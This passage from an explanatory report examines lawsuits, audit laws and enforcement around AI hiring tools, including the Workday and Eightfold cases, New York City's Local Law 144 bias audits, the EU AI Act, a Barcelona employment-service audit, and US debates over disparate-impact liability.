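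Workday's strongest factual argument is that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. The company says the plaintiffs' own statements describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of its AI features and nearly 500 that had not. On those figures, fewer than one in five of the employers used the features, so many of the rejections must have had other causes.

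But this comparison can't show that the tools are fair, because it includes no younger applicants and most applications fail anyway. If a tool cut someone's chance of an interview from 2% to 1%, 100 applications would bring one interview on average instead of two, and a few personal accounts would not reveal the difference. Evidence about who was scored is also lacking, partly because the plaintiffs have limited access to customers' records.

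Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If that is right, the age claim has a serious gap, since the plaintiffs need evidence on both age and causation to win.

No court has yet decided whether any Workday tool disadvantages applicants because of race, sex, age or disability, whether a tool caused Mobley's rejections, or whether Workday in fact acted as the employers' agent. If Lin splits up the collective, each person would still need statistics about many other applicants to prove a disparate impact, but would have to obtain them alone.

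### A lawsuit for access to the scores

Another lawsuit does not depend on proving bias. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants argue that the hiring-software company Eightfold compiles reports on applicants as a credit bureau does. If so, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require employers to tell applicants about a report and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could then dispute any errors.

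The plaintiffs therefore don't need to compare themselves with other applicants, but they must persuade the court that a law written for credit bureaus and background checks covers AI hiring scores. Even if they succeed, their access may be incomplete, because the act's general right to see one's file excludes "risk scores or predictors". A copy of one report wouldn't show how the software treats different groups, but an applicant in Mobley's position could learn from it whether software had assessed the application, and could then have something specific to challenge.

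## Laws that require bias tests, and what they have found

Mobley and the people who joined his case have struggled to get the records they need to compare older and younger applicants. A law can make this easier for applicants by requiring employers to have such comparisons done and publish the results. New York City was the first place in the world to require this for commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

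### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar statistics to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. DCWP has given auditors an example of the third case, in which recruiters pick ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

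Suppose two employers use the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and gives experience and a written test 30% each. The second gives experience 40% and the score and test 30% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, although any bias in the scores is the same at both. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets the definition.

DCWP's guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says the law also leaves out software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because it protects only people who have applied for a specific job. The audit has to cover sex and race but can omit age and disability, which are both at issue in Mobley's case.

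### What the audit calculates

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio is then a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

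The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

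This law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and continue to use the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The scoring rate can also miss a large disparity. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, its real selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33.

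For small groups, a low ratio may mean little. In an example in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would be 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance.

### Few audits, and what they leave out

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audits in late 2023 as a job-seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

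These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

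The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because applicants could use them in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. In a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

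*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier results because each audit contains many ratios. The reports in the earlier study had about 30 each, and if nine low ratios in 386 is the normal frequency and they occur at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one. Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups.

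Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, more applicants had missing data than complete data. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest possible selection rate for each group, as if everyone with missing data belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all:

lowest rate = number selected ÷ (number of known applicants + number with missing data)

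Suppose a tool selected 90 of 200 applicants known to be Black, or 45%, and the most selected group has a rate of 50%, so the published ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants gave no race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the rate would be 90 out of 250, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% under the more plausible assumption that people with missing data have the same demographic mix as everyone else. DCWP doesn't allow auditors to fill the gap by inferring anyone's race or sex.

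Some audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. An employer can rely on data pooled from many companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The companies need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. As the pymetrics records showed, a pooled ratio can be well above 0.8 when the ratios for some positions are far below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues think that reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably share some analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

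An auditor may use test data if there aren't enough real records, as 16% of the reports did. In one audit, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores will produce similar rates for every large group, however biased the actual tool is.

### Weak enforcement

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same bias audits and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

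*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that DCWP had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants who haven't received a notice seldom know that a tool has scored them.

DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement could lead to more audits, but they would still have to measure only what the law requires now.

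### European duties and sensitive data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the company that develops a system responsible for most of the work, starting before release. Its high-risk category includes AI for hiring and systems that public agencies use to assess people for benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as could happen when the Dutch agencies retrained their fraud models on cases that the models had selected.

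Testing for racial bias requires information about race, which EU law restricts. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of personal data that organisations generally may not process. The AI Act as adopted makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems when the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so it may be broader by the time the duties apply. Tests for bias by sex, age or nationality don't need the exception, because these are not special categories.

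There are good reasons for both the restriction and the exception. The Dutch tax authority recorded nationality and used it to pick people for checks, so applicants may reasonably worry about what an organisation will do with such data. But bias tests need such data, and because of gaps in pymetrics' records, researchers could not test many of the positions for racial bias.

The Act also requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its use. These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

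### Following candidates through a whole hiring process

Developers may find monitoring difficult because the records that would reveal a disparity often belong to the organisation using the system. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) used such records to audit Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service. The service's analysts receive vacancies from employers, search for suitable job-seekers on the commercial platform TalentClue, and send the employer a shortlist. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

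The audit divided the process into seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision, and examined how bias could enter at each stage and what records existed. It then compared the candidates with Barcelona's workforce, and compared shortlisting rates by sex, age, origin, pay and type of contract.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates for shortlisting were less even:

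| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

In 15 of 20 sectors, the service also matched women to vacancies with lower pay than those it matched to men.

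These disparities don't prove that equally qualified women did worse, because the data contained nothing about skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap for full-time jobs, since analysts chose the matches. But analysts may have known that some candidates wanted part-time work. The candidate's sex was also missing from 24% of the records.

Two other findings are weaker than they look. The data included no candidates over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may have been excluded from the service, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. The service also sent none of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates on to an employer, but at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, it would have sent only one or two.

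The audit also found that TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Nobody recorded when analysts used these filters, which search terms they entered, which people the search left out, or why they rejected a candidate. The vendor did not tell Barcelona Activa or the auditors how it ranks candidates. The auditors therefore couldn't tell how much of each gap came from the software, the analysts or the candidates available.

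Galdón-Clavell says that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory, but this is doubtful. New York's law would probably not have required an audit, because the analysts were searching a database and most of the candidates had not applied for the specific job. If an auditor had still calculated a yearly ratio for shortlisting, the result would have depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio rose from roughly 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule, to almost 0.9, which passes.

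This change over time is the main argument for continuous monitoring, which Galdón-Clavell recommends. Her company, Eticas, carries out audits and so has an interest in the idea, but the change is real. A single test in 2022 would have missed the much larger gap in 2017.

### Federal retreat and new state rules

New York's law relies on other authorities to act on a bad result, and US federal agencies have become less willing to act. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed them to give disparate-impact cases lower priority.

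On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

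The opinion doesn't bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment section of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so applicants can still sue over race or sex. New York's impact ratio would also still apply if the guidelines were withdrawn, because DCWP put the formula in its own rules.

Illinois and Connecticut have also passed laws on employers' use of AI, but neither requires a yearly published audit like New York City's. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. It also requires employers to notify people that they use AI, but Cunningham and Witt report that the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so. Since October 2026, Connecticut has not let employers cite their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim.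 From October 2027, employers there must also tell applicants the tool's name, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses. Earlier versions of the Connecticut bill would have made employers give the main reasons for a rejection, but legislators dropped this requirement.

California's civil rights rules have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. Under these rules, an employer's bias tests are relevant in a discrimination case, and employers must keep the tools' data for four years, which could help applicants prove a pattern of discrimination. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's requirements for employers as increasingly complex. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but replaced it with a new statute in May 2026.

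### Whether the law should forbid unintended disparities

Disagreements about these rules are often about whether a disparity can be unlawful in itself or is only evidence of an intention to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the second view. It argues that the EEOC's guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making", because adjusting a statistic is the easiest way to avoid being sued over it.

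That concern has some basis. pymetrics rejected versions of its models that failed the four-fifths rule, and Amsterdam weighted past cases differently by nationality. One can reply that both did this before scoring anyone, and that every applicant was then scored by the same model. That won't satisfy someone who thinks race should play no part in the design either.

The best argument for disparate-impact duties is that a test of intent misses most of the bias models learn from records. The bias in the US health-care score, for example, came from a poorly chosen label and seems to have been unintended. If employers are liable only for intentional discrimination, they have little reason to look for such mistakes in a hiring tool. Hill (2026), in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*, reports that civil rights advocates fear the DOJ's opinion will make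 discrimination harder for Black workers and others to prove.

The opinion would also make it much easier for an employer to defend a disparity as a business necessity. If a rule against two-year employment gaps excludes more women than men, the employer would have to show under the older standard that the job requires recent experience. Under the opinion, it would need to show only that the rule is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

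Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and propose an alternative that is less harmful and equally effective. These requirements are reasonable for someone who can examine the practice, but much harder to meet when the practice is a secret model, because showing that another model would work as well requires applicants' records and some measure of how well the people hired performed.

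The drawbacks of these duties depend partly on how employers respond. If employers look for better predictors, as the researchers did when they replaced cost with illness in the health-care score, both applicants and employers may gain. If they set informal quotas or abandon useful tests, the critics have a stronger case. There is little evidence on which response is more common. One employer in Wright and colleagues' study said it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants presumably now depend more on human recruiters, and no law requires the employer to publish an impact ratio for the recruiters' decisions.
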